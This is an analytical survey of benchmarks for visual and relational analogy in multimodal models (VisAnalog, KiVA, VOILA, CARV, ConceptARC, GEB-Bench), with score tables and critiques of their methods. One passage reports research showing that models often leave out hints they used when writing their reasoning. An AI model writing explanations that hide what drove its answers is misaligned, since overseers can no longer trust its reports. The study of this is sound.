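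A model judge checks whether each link is true and how specific it is. A link scores 5 if at most ten people or things could take its place, and 1 if there are 5,000 or more. Johnson's link to Antonio Banderas, her former stepfather, therefore scores higher than her link to one of her many co-stars. A path gets the score of its weakest link, or zero if any link is false, so adding steps can't raise the score, unlike in MM-OPERA. Paths that resemble ones already counted add less to the total.

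GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest. More reasoning considerably improved the score of one OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, but made little difference to another, gpt-oss-120b. Wadhwa and colleagues designed these open-ended questions partly because they consider word puzzles such as the Remote Associates Test fairly easy for language models, which have often seen the standard items in training. The text-only scores on the picture benchmark also suggest that language models find such puzzles fairly easy, even though the benchmark's puzzles are new.

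## VisAnalog: applying a visual change to a new photograph

The cocktail puzzle and the question about the lion and football depend on facts that a solver may not know. Other tests use relations that are visible in the pictures. They share the A:B::C:D form of MM-OPERA's in-context questions, but B is A after a visual change, such as being turned upside down, and D is C after the same change.

The task has two parts, identifying the change and applying it. In two earlier tests, KiVA and VOILA, models identified a change more easily than they applied it. Results from VisAnalog, which came out in May 2026, suggest the opposite.

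### KiVA: changes that young children can follow

Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024), in *KiVA*, took 3D models of toys and household objects and changed one thing at a time: colour, size, number, rotation or reflection. The benchmark has 1,400 such changes, and a harder version for adults has 2,900. Each item leads to up to three multiple-choice questions:

1. What kind of thing changed, such as size or colour? (The chance level is 25 per cent.)
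2. How did it change, for instance by a turn of 90 or 180 degrees? (33 per cent)
3. Which of three before-and-after pairs shows the same change in a new object? (33 per cent)

Yiu and colleagues compared four models with 250 adults and 42 children aged three to five. The models generally did best on the first question and worst on the third, while adults were nearly perfect on all three. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model, did well on colour and size but did worse than the children on number and reflection. Telling models the correct answer to the second question did not reliably help them answer the third.

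Yiu and colleagues conclude that models can know a rule and still fail to extend it to a new object. But some of these failures may be failures to identify a change. In the third question, the model sees three finished changes and has to recognise the right one, rather than work out what the new object would look like. A model that is bad at seeing rotations will fail even if it knows it is looking for a 90-degree turn.

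The gap between identifying and applying also varies a lot between later models. Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, ran three of them on 700 KiVA items, with these scores in per cent:

| Model | What changed | How it changed | Same change in a new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3 | 81.9 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3 | 81.0 | 39.3 |
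| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 65.1 | 54.9 |

Gemini did better on the third question than on the second, while Claude scored only 6 points above chance on the third. Das and colleagues warn that the models may have been trained on KiVA, which is public. A high score also doesn't necessarily reflect a general ability. *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA Challenge* (Salvà Soler, 2025) describes a network designed for that one task, which scored 95.9 per cent in a competition based on the benchmark.

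### VOILA: two dogs, four dogs

The pictures in *VOILA* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2025) show simple scenes that vary in number, subject and action. For example, if two dogs walking become four dogs walking, then one bear reading should become three bears reading. An image model generated the pictures, and the tested models described the missing scene in their own words. GPT-4o scored the answers.

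In the harder of VOILA's two versions, some properties follow no rule. If the three pictures show three unrelated animals, the correct answer is that the fourth could show any animal. Yilmaz and colleagues call these properties distractions. They scored each step separately, and GPT-4o's results, in per cent, were:

| Version | Describing the pictures | Identifying the relations | Applying them | People's final answers |
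|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without distractions | 78.5 | 38.6 | 29.0 | 69.7 |
| With distractions | 78.9 | 42.8 | 6.4 | 71.4 |

The best model on the harder version, Llama 3.2, got 13.2 per cent of the final answers right.

Yilmaz and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the correct result of the previous step, again on the harder version. It identified the relations 97 per cent of the time when given correct descriptions, but applied them only 17 per cent of the time when given the correct relations. The distractions seem to account for much of this gap. GPT-4o's score for applying relations was three-quarters of its score for identifying them when there were no distractions, and about a seventh when there were.

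The rules for subjects and actions also require little transfer. Either the property stays the same, so the answer takes it from the third picture, or the third picture repeats the property from the first, so the answer takes it from the second. Only the number can require a value that none of the pictures shows.

As in CREATE, the task was harder with pictures than with words. When GPT-4o had to answer without going through the steps, it got 22 per cent of the questions right from pictures and 49 per cent from descriptions of them, on the version without distractions.

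### How VisAnalog works

VisAnalog uses ordinary photographs and exact edits. Li, Chickering and colleagues (2026), in *VISANALOG*, picked two unrelated photographs, A and C, and ran the same edits on both to make B and D. The model sees A, B and C, and answers a multiple-choice question about D, which stays hidden. There are five kinds of edit:

- zooming in on the centre
- swapping two quarters of the picture
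- rotating it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees
- flipping it horizontally or vertically
- rotating the hue, which moves every colour the same distance around the colour wheel

Each question uses one to four of these, always in this order. The prompt lists the possible edits, so the model only has to work out which ones turned A into B, out of more than 500 combinations.

In the paper's main example, C is a photograph of an aircraft, and the question is about the large text on its fuselage. In one option, the text is blue, upside down, mirrored and in the bottom-right quarter of the picture. Another option is identical except that the text is gold.

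A solver has to compare A with B to find the edits, then work out how each one changes the text. A swap of quarters could move it, a rotation or flip could turn it over, and a hue rotation would change its colour. Blue and gold are roughly opposite on the colour wheel, so a hue rotation of 180 degrees turns one into the other. A solver who gets only the hue wrong could therefore choose the wrong one of these two options.

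Other questions have similar traps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, with instructions to base the wrong options on likely mistakes, such as skipping an edit or applying the edits in the wrong order. Human annotators then removed questions that had an ambiguous change from A to B or no single right answer, leaving 617.

### What the two controls rule out

In the first control, the model sees the true D and answers the same question. This tests whether models can answer the question from the picture. If they failed here, a low score on the main task could just mean that the questions were unclear or the details too hard to see. Accuracy on this control was often above 80 per cent.

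These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues had already dropped every question that neither Qwen2.5-VL-72B nor Llama 3.2 90B could answer when shown D, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B is also one of the models they tested.

In the second control, the model sees C in place of D. If general expectations or superficial cues were enough, it would still often choose the right answer. Accuracy was near or below the chance level of 25 per cent, so the unedited photograph is not enough to identify the answer.

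A model can score below chance here because some wrong options describe the result of skipping an edit. On a one-step question, that result is C itself, so a model that reads C correctly will pick that wrong option. The control is therefore less informative about general expectations, because seeing C leads to this mistake. Asking the question with no picture would test those expectations more directly.

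The same option, which describes C unchanged, may make the main task slightly easier to guess. In that task, the model can reject this option because D is an edited version of C. Guessing among the other three would give 33 per cent accuracy.

### Accuracy by number of edits

The table gives accuracy on the main task in per cent:

| Solver | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
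| People | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| o3 | 77.4 | 66.0 | 49.0 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3 | 59.7 | 51.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.4 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 51.3 | 32.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.8 | 39.6 | 43.3 | 52.0 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 77.4 per cent on questions with one edit but 30.7 per cent on those with four. The published percentages imply only 75 four-edit questions, so the four-edit score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way and is not clearly above chance.

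The human figures come from an even smaller sample. Two people answered ten questions for each number of edits and settled their disagreements by discussion, so the fall from 100 to 90 per cent reflects one wrong answer. A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56 per cent to almost 100. Two people who confer also tend to score higher than one person working alone. Still, the gap between people and o3 on four edits is far too wide to be due to chance.

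Qwen2.5-VL-72B does not follow this pattern. Its accuracy fell from 51.8 per cent with one edit to 39.6 per cent with two, then rose to 52.0 per cent with four, where it beat every other model by more than 20 points. The rise could be noise, but the lead on four-edit questions is less likely to be. The filter is one possible cause. If Qwen sometimes picked an answer because of its wording, the filter would have kept more of the questions on which that habit gave the right answer. Li and colleagues could check this by scoring Qwen on the questions that a filter using only Llama would have kept.

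### Where the errors come from

Errors that build up from one edit to the next would produce a decline much like o3's. Suppose a model handles each edit correctly with probability q and guesses among the four options if it gets any edit wrong. Its accuracy on a question with k edits is then

qᵏ + (1 − qᵏ)/4

For o3, the one-edit score implies that q is about 0.70. The formula then predicts 62, 51 and 43 per cent for two, three and four edits. The actual scores were 66, 49 and 31, so the fit is good up to three edits, but the prediction for four is too high. For InternVL3.5-38B, the formula predicts 34, 28 and 26 per cent, close to the actual 32, 22 and 27.

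This model is rough because some edits are harder than others, and the number of edits is an imperfect measure of difficulty. For example, rotating a picture by 180 degrees and then flipping it horizontally gives the same result as one vertical flip, so a solver could treat the two edits as one.

The formula doesn't show whether the errors come from identifying the edits or from applying them. To find out, Li and colleagues gave two models C and a list of the exact edits, so that they no longer had to compare A with B. Accuracy in the three conditions, in per cent, was:

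| Model | What it saw | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | D | 80.5 | 79.2 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | C and the list of edits | 70.8 | 70.4 | 62.4 | 53.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | A, B and C | 51.3 | 32.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | D | 73.9 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | C and the list of edits | 72.1 | 67.9 | 61.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | A, B and C | 58.4 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |

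When shown D, both models did about as well on four edits as on two. Heavily edited pictures were therefore no harder to read, and the decline on the main task must come from working out D.

Most of the loss came from failing to identify the relation. With two edits, the list raised InternVL's accuracy by 38 points and Qwen3-VL's by 34. Errors in applying the edits also grew with the number of edits. Even with the list, InternVL scored 10 points lower than it did with D in view on one edit, and 27 points lower on four. With four edits, the two kinds of loss look about equal, but the figures probably understate how hard it was to identify the edits, because accuracy on the main task was already near chance and had little room to fall.

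Loss of visual detail is a weaker explanation, at least for single edits. When Qwen3-VL was given the one edit, it did almost as well as when it was shown D, so it must have kept the details of C that it needed. With four edits, a model might lose an edit or the location of something in the picture, and these results don't distinguish between the two. Li and colleagues ran this test only on the two open models, so o3 may fail for different reasons.

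The conflict with KiVA and VOILA probably comes more from the questions than from the models. KiVA shows one change to an isolated object and lists a few possible descriptions of the change, so it is easy to identify. In VisAnalog, the model has to find up to four changes in a busy photograph. Applying a change may also be easier in VisAnalog, because a model that knows the picture was rotated by 180 degrees can choose "upside down" without working out what the rest of the photograph would look like.

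### Results on related tasks

No VisAnalog scores appear to have been published for models released in 2026, but several studies from that year test parts of the task.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested whether models can apply a change named in the question. They showed nine open models a short string of characters and asked what it would read after a 180-degree rotation, which turns "p6" into "9d", for example. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly read 93 per cent of the original strings and 95 per cent of the rotated ones, but when shown only the original, it correctly predicted the rotated string just 2 per cent of the time. The best model predicted it correctly 6 per cent of the time.

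Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72 per cent on VisAnalog's one-edit questions when the edit was known. Wang and colleagues' task is stricter because the model must produce every character instead of choosing from options. The contrast suggests that a model can predict roughly what an edit does but not the exact result. The models also did poorly when given the strings as text, so vision isn't the only problem.

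Newer models can miss a single rotation as well. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if rotating one image could produce another. GPT-5.2 recognised 53 per cent of true rotations for printed letters and 70 per cent for characters from 50 handwritten scripts. Models did much better on photographs than on sketches, so this weakness may matter less in VisAnalog. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) also found that the best models struggled with mental rotation in *LEVANTE-bench*, which compares models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12.

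Image generators can now attempt the last step by drawing image D. In *Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model judge scored such drawings out of 100, mostly for correctness but partly for visual quality and structure. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview scored 52.5 on analogies based on changes such as rotation and reflection, and 69.9 on those based on changes such as colour and scale. The older GPT Image 1 scored 29.6 and 22.3 respectively.

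A low score can also reflect poor drawing. On a sample of 200 items from all the benchmark's tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview scored 59.1 when it had to work out the answer from the pictures and 64.0 when Liu and colleagues told it what to draw.

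## CARV and ConceptARC: combining relations and checking the rule behind the answer

In VisAnalog, one pair of photographs shows all the edits the model has to apply. CARV, a 5,500-item benchmark from March 2026, splits the changes across two pairs of pictures, and the model has to combine those changes. A 2025 study of ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, asked models to state the rule as well as apply it. Many of the models' correct answers came with a rule that the puzzles' designers did not intend.

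### How CARV combines changes

*CARV* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes each picture by five properties: an everyday item, the number of items (one or two), a piece of furniture (a table or chair), the furniture's colour (wood, red or blue), and the item's position relative to the furniture. It represents a change as (property, old value → new value), and T(I, I′) is the set of changes that turns picture I into picture I′.

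In the paper's introductory example, wooden furniture turns red in one pair, and one item becomes two in the other:

- T₁ = {(colour, wood → red)}
- T₂ = {(number, one → two)}
- T₁ ∪ T₂ = {(colour, wood → red), (number, one → two)}

If the third picture shows one bottle on a wooden table, the answer is two bottles on a red table. The model writes a caption for the missing picture, and GPT-4o compares it with the correct caption. GPT-4o's verdicts matched human labels for 98 per cent of 200 answers.

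The pairs in the benchmark itself each contain at least two changes. Suppose that the first pair changes the colour and the number, while the second makes the same colour change and moves the item from on the table to under it. The prompt tells the model which operation to use:

| Operation | Which changes it keeps | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Those in either pair | Colour, number and position |
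| Intersection | Those in both pairs | Colour |
| Difference | Those in the first pair but not the second | Number |

In the shared-source version, both pairs and the question start from the same picture, so a model can merge the two altered pictures without representing the changes as rules. In the different-source version, all three starting pictures differ, so the model has to separate each change from its scene. But every new value still appears in one of the pictures, so the model can copy "red" and "two" from them.

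### Scores on single and combined changes

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the strongest models and GPT-4o, all from 2025 or earlier. The single-pair questions also have two changes.

| Solver | Single pair | Union, shared source | Intersection, shared source | Difference, shared source | Union, different sources | Intersection, different sources | Difference, different sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
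| People | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.2 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 59.0 | 51.0 | 73.0 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | 51.6 | 62.8 | 59.4 | 40.4 | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0 | 49.4 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 64.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.7 | 33.6 | 56.8 | 33.3 | 20.8 | 59.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 44.8 | 27.2 | 34.0 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.0 | 21.2 |

The human scores come from three people, and Du and colleagues don't report how many questions each answered. Still, near-perfect scores are plausible because the scenes are very simple.

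GPT-5.1 fell from 81.2 per cent on single pairs to 51.0 per cent on unions from different sources, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79.2 to 40.4 per cent. Some of this fall would occur even if combining the changes added no difficulty, because the model has to get two pairs right. If GPT-5.1 had an independent 81.2 per cent chance of getting each pair right, it would score 0.812², or about 66 per cent. That is close to its score with a shared source but 15 points above its score with different sources. The same calculation gives Gemini 2.5 Pro about 63 per cent, well above both of its union scores.

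### Why intersections are easier than unions

With different sources, GPT-5.1 scored 22 points higher on intersections than on unions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27 points higher. An intersection leaves fewer changes to apply, because two different sets of two changes can share at most one, while their union contains three or four.

To test whether this matters, Du and colleagues compared unions that had three changes with unions that had four. GPT-5.1 scored 85 per cent with three changes and 88 with four, Gemini 2.5 Pro 82 and 91, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85 and 74. They saw no clear trend and concluded that the difficulty lies in the operation itself. But they didn't test answers with only one change, the case that would explain the intersections.

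A model can also miss some changes and still get an intersection right. In the example above, missing the change in number makes the union wrong but doesn't affect the intersection. Suppose a model detects each change independently with probability q = 0.8. It then has a 64 per cent chance (q²) of detecting the shared change in both pairs, as an intersection requires, but only a 41 per cent chance (q⁴) of detecting all the changes in a union of four.

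This explanation is incomplete. When the pairs share a change, a model can detect it in either pair, so the chance of getting the union right rises to 61 per cent. By the same reasoning, differences should be about as easy as intersections, but all five models did worse on differences. A difference depends on the order of the pairs, which may cause extra mistakes.

Different sources lowered every model's union score, but four of the five models did slightly better on intersections. The shared change may be easier to spot when the scenes have little else in common.

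### Finding the first wrong step

To find out where models go wrong, Du and colleagues had them write out their work in four steps:

1. **Perception:** describe the pictures and what changed in each pair.
2. **Decomposition:** rewrite what changed as separate changes to single properties.
3. **Composition:** take the union, intersection or difference.
4. **Application:** apply the result to the third picture and describe the answer.

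GPT-5.1 then compared each step with the correct result and identified the first step that failed. Closed models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini mostly failed at decomposition, while open models mostly failed at perception. Few failed first at composition or application.

GPT-5.1, which also judged its own work, agreed with human labels in 82 per cent of 120 cases, with a kappa of 0.63. These figures imply that about half of the cases would have matched by chance. Because nearly one verdict in five was wrong, the diagnosis can identify a dominant problem but can't reliably rank two that are close.

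A larger problem is that decomposition failures include failures of wording. The judge is told to reject "position of the cup changes from on to under" because the property should be just "position". In one published failure, a model wrote that toilet paper moves from the floor to the top of the chair, instead of that the item's position changes. A rule about toilet paper may not transfer to a picture of a cup, but a model could word the rule this way and still apply the change correctly.

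Du and colleagues checked the effect of the wording on 100 union questions. They required the fixed format, then allowed free wording, and finally gave the models the correct list of changes. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | Fixed format | Free wording | Given the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60 | 78 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 86 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77 | 90 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 51 | 86 |

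They conclude that the format has only a slight effect. However, GPT-5.1 scored 34 points lower in the fixed format than when it was given the changes, and free wording recovered 18 of those points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it recovered 13 of 22.

The last column shows that models can usually combine and apply changes once they know them, which agrees with the VisAnalog result. It doesn't show that decomposition is the bottleneck, because a model given the list doesn't need to look at the example pairs. Some of the gain could come from avoiding mistakes in reading those pictures.

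Writing out the steps also helped on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86 per cent in the fixed format, compared with at most 51.6 per cent on unions when it only had to give an answer. Its low score in the main test is therefore partly due to the prompt.

Counting only the first failure can also hide later ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, used a similar method on three sets of visual puzzles and attributed about 80 per cent of failures to perception. On one set, Bongard-LOGO, they then gave GPT-4o a written description of each picture. Its errors fell from 38 to 27 in 100 puzzles, but the number in which it first failed at finding the rule rose from 5 to 12. Evidently, GPT-4o could not find the rule for some of the puzzles it had misread, even with the descriptions.

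### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

CARV's diagnosis applies mainly to wrong answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) also examines the rules behind correct ones. It uses ConceptARC, whose 480 questions cover 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each question shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

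The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a number from 0 to 9 standing for the colour of each cell. They had to return a rule in words and a finished grid, which counted as correct only if every cell was right. Researchers then sorted the rules into three classes:

- **Correct and intended:** the rule uses the concept that the designers had in mind.
- **Correct but unintended:** the rule fits the examples in some other way.
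- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fit the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the middle colour in a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest numbers and returned the second smallest, which happened to be right.

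These rules differ from the surface matching in the child's dog-and-doghouse item because the model has found some relation. But that relation is between arbitrary colour codes, so it would no longer hold if someone renumbered the colours.

Four researchers independently classified a sample of 192 rules. Each pair agreed 84.8 per cent of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.70, so the classes are fairly reliable but involve some judgement.

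### Correct answers from unintended rules

With text grids, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6 per cent of the questions when it could run Python code. People, who saw images, solved 73 per cent. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 27 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 28 per cent for Gemini and 19 per cent for Claude.

The published figure for people is about 7 per cent of all their correct answers, including the 19 per cent whose rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those answers raises the figure to 9 per cent. If every unclassified rule had been unintended or incorrect, it would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the unclassified rules.

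People also never saw the colour numbers, so they couldn't use them as a shortcut. But when o3 worked from images, 30 per cent of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The numbers may have contributed even then, since o3 could use code to convert an image into numbers.

The models used unintended rules more often for some concepts than for others. On puzzles about which shape lies on top of a stack, 71 per cent of their correct rules for text grids were unintended. For example, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because parts of a covered shape are hidden, but it would fail if the top shape were thin.

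### Correct rules that fail in execution

Models can also state the intended rule and still get the grid wrong. The published breakdown gives these figures, in per cent, for models that could run code:

| Model and input | Correct grids | Intended rules | Share of intended rules with a wrong grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 46 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 57 | 23 |
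| o3, images | 29.2 | 40 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 23 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 14 | 72 |

With text input, Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3 did, although o3's grids were correct 20 percentage points more often. A small part of that gap is due to formatting. Accepting correct grids in the wrong format would raise Claude's accuracy to 59.2 per cent.

With images, accuracy alone underestimates the models' ability to find rules. Gemini gave the intended rule four times as often as it gave the correct grid. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or a misplaced object, in 49 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

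In CARV, by contrast, models that had the correct changes rarely failed to apply them. The form of the answer probably explains much of this difference, since a caption such as "two bottles on a red table" needs only a few correct details, whereas every cell in a grid must be correct.

### Whether the model used the rule it stated

A stated rule is evidence about how a model reached its answer, but the model could have used one rule and written down another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, and for every model, more than 92 per cent of the rules did. When the grid is correct, this check can't show which rule the model used, because an unintended rule can produce the same grid as the intended one. For example, a model may have removed objects because they were at the top and bottom, then described them by their size, or the reverse.

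Written explanations can also leave out what led to an answer. Researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The ConceptARC rules are part of the answer, not the reasoning before it, so they could be more or less accurate than that reasoning about what led to the answer.

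People's explanations are imperfect too. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people's stated rules were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to follow. A vague rule may be easier to accept as the intended one, so the ConceptARC comparison could favour people.

Changing the puzzles can provide evidence about the rule a model uses without relying on its explanations. In a preliminary test on ARC-AGI-1, the harder set of puzzles on which ConceptARC is modelled, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten numbers that represent colours with symbols such as "!" and "?" and changed nothing else. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77 to 63 per cent in one run and from 81 to 67 per cent in another. A solver that relied only on shapes and positions should not be affected. But unfamiliar symbols might also be harder for a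 model to process, so shuffling the numbers among the colours would be a better test.

Testing a model on more grids per task can also expose a rule that works only by coincidence. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test grids, and gives them to models as text. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models tested, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the tasks but all ten in only 23 per cent. It may have found rules that fit only some of the grids, or found the right rule and made mistakes applying it.

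A third approach is to test the same rule in several ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on five tasks using the rule of each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle: write it as a program, judge whether examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid. The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the original puzzles, but succeeded at all five tasks for only 21 to 58 per cent.

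Sometimes a model wrote a correct program but failed when asked to judge examples, invent one or work backwards. In 79 per cent of those failures, the wrong answer contradicted the model's own program. The model may have settled on a different rule, rather than failing to apply the same one, because each test took place in a new conversation and it had to work out the rule again. When Beger and colleagues gave the older models the same ConceptARC questions three times, the class of the stated rule stayed the same in all three runs for only 54 to 56 per cent of the questions.

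## GEB-Bench: matching pictures to stories by shared structure

The ConceptARC study compared the rule a model stated with the grid it produced. GEB-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2026, makes a similar comparison with pictures and stories. In some questions, the model names the structure of a picture or a story. In others, it sees a picture and picks the story with the same structure. Models often name all the structures correctly and still pick the wrong story.

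### One structure in four forms

The benchmark takes its name from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which follows the same patterns through mathematics, art and music. It covers 25 structures, such as recursion, tiling and symmetry, in four forms:

- 210 **scenes**, which are pictures from an image generator
- 121 **stories**, whose telling follows the structure
- 49 **diagrams** made of dots, lines and simple shapes
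- 25 **mathematical statements**, one for each structure

Tiling, for example, means that a pattern coincides with itself when shifted. Formally, T + λ = T, where T is the pattern and λ is any shift that leaves it unchanged. A scene can show this as a grid of salt pans. A tiling story uses the same sentence template eight times, with different words in three slots. In structure-mapping theory's terms, the scene and the story share relations but need not share attributes.

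In a naming question, the model chooses a label from a list that describes each structure. The list has either all 25 structures (chance level 4 per cent) or four (25 per cent). In a matching question, the model sees one item and four candidates in another form, and picks the candidate with the same structure (chance level 25 per cent). Every question has one official answer, so scoring does not require a model judge.

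### The right labels and the wrong story

In one published example, the scene shows a tiling. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled the scene correctly and gave each of the four candidate stories its intended label. Only one story had the label "tiling", but when asked to match the scene to a story, Gemini chose one of the other three.

The model answered each question separately, so it chose a story without access to its labels. Anyone who had all five labels could answer by finding the two that agree. The model may have compared the structures badly, or it may not have interpreted the picture as a tiling.

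To see how common this is, Zhang and colleagues looked only at questions on which a model had labelled the scene and all four stories correctly. On those questions, the models chose the right story this often:

| Model | Direct matching, all five labels correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.6% |

Always picking the story with the same label as the scene would score 100 per cent on these questions. Yang and colleagues found something similar in CREATE, where models could name all three cues and still miss the link.

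Getting every label right made surprisingly little difference to the models' scores. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 per cent on all 210 questions, 4 points below its score on the questions where it had every label right. GPT-5.2 scored 43.8 per cent on all questions and did no better on those where it had every label right.

Lucky guesses at the labels can't explain much of the loss in matching. GPT-5.2 chose the correct label from four options for 81.9 per cent of the scenes. If it knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, about one in fourteen of its correct labels would be a guess, and the loss in matching is far larger than that.

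### Matching by labels

The fixed rule can also be applied to the whole test, including questions on which the model gets some labels wrong. Multiplying a model's accuracy on scenes by its accuracy on stories gives a rough estimate of how often both the scene and the right story would get the correct label. If the model received the scene's label, only its accuracy on stories would matter. The table compares these estimates with the actual matching scores, in per cent:

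| Model | Naming the scene (4 options) | Naming a story (25 options) | Estimate with own labels | Estimate with scene's label supplied | Actual direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.1 | 90.9 | 80 | 91 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.6 | 91.7 | 80 | 92 | 66.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 82.9 | 81.0 | 67 | 81 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 | 63 | 77 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81.4 | 63.6 | 52 | 64 | 39.5 |

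The estimates assume that mistakes on scenes and stories are independent, and they give no credit for guesses when no labels agree. Even so, all five models would probably do better if a program collected their labels and applied the rule than they do when asked for the story directly. For GPT-5.2, the difference is about 19 points.

Supplying the scene's label would remove any mistakes in reading the picture, raising the estimates by 11 to 14 points. Separately, the models score 8 to 22 points lower when they match directly than they would using their own labels.

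The size of this loss depends on the details of the test. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.2 chose the right story for 69 per cent of the scenes it had labelled correctly. The later figure is 43.2 per cent, even though it covers only questions on which GPT-5.2 had also labelled the stories correctly. Gemma-4-31B's score on all matching questions rose from 33.8 to 44.8 per cent between the two versions.

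GPT-5.5's large lead over GPT-5.2 may also come partly from how long each model reasoned. Zhang and colleagues don't report which reasoning settings they used. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists settings from no reasoning to extra high, with medium as the default, and OpenAI says the available settings vary by model. The results don't include OpenAI's later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Stories are harder to match than mathematics

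Models did much better when the candidates were mathematical statements. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Naming the scene (4 options) | Scene to mathematics | Story to mathematics | Scene to story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.6 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 66.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 82.9 | 67.1 | 71.1 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9 | 63.8 | 66.1 | 43.8 |

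Gemini 3.8 Flash lost less than 1 point when it had to match a scene to a mathematical statement instead of naming the scene's structure, but it lost 21 points when it had to match the scene to a story. Switching from a picture to another form therefore doesn't explain the larger drop. Difficulty reading the stories isn't the main cause either, because Gemini could name their structures and match them to mathematical statements.

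In the scene-to-story questions, the shared structure is explicit in neither the picture nor the story. A mathematical statement about tiling, by contrast, describes little besides repeating patterns, which narrows what the model has to look for in the picture. A story about a lamp-maker or a flood contains many relations, and so does a picture. The model has to find one that both share, with no indication of which one it is.

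GPT-5.2 and Gemma-4-31B also lost 16 to 18 points when matching scenes to mathematics. The missing list of structures may contribute, or the models may have trouble understanding some of the statements.

### Larger models and busier pictures

The four sizes of Qwen3-VL show that a model can get much better at naming without getting much better at matching scenes to stories. B stands for billions of parameters, and the scores are in per cent:

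| Size | Naming a scene (25 options) | Naming a story (25 options) | Scene to mathematics | Scene to story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 31.0 | 24.0 | 32.4 | 28.6 |
| 4B | 42.4 | 33.1 | 47.6 | 39.5 |
| 8B | 50.0 | 38.8 | 50.5 | 35.2 |
| 32B | 60.5 | 63.6 | 54.8 | 39.5 |

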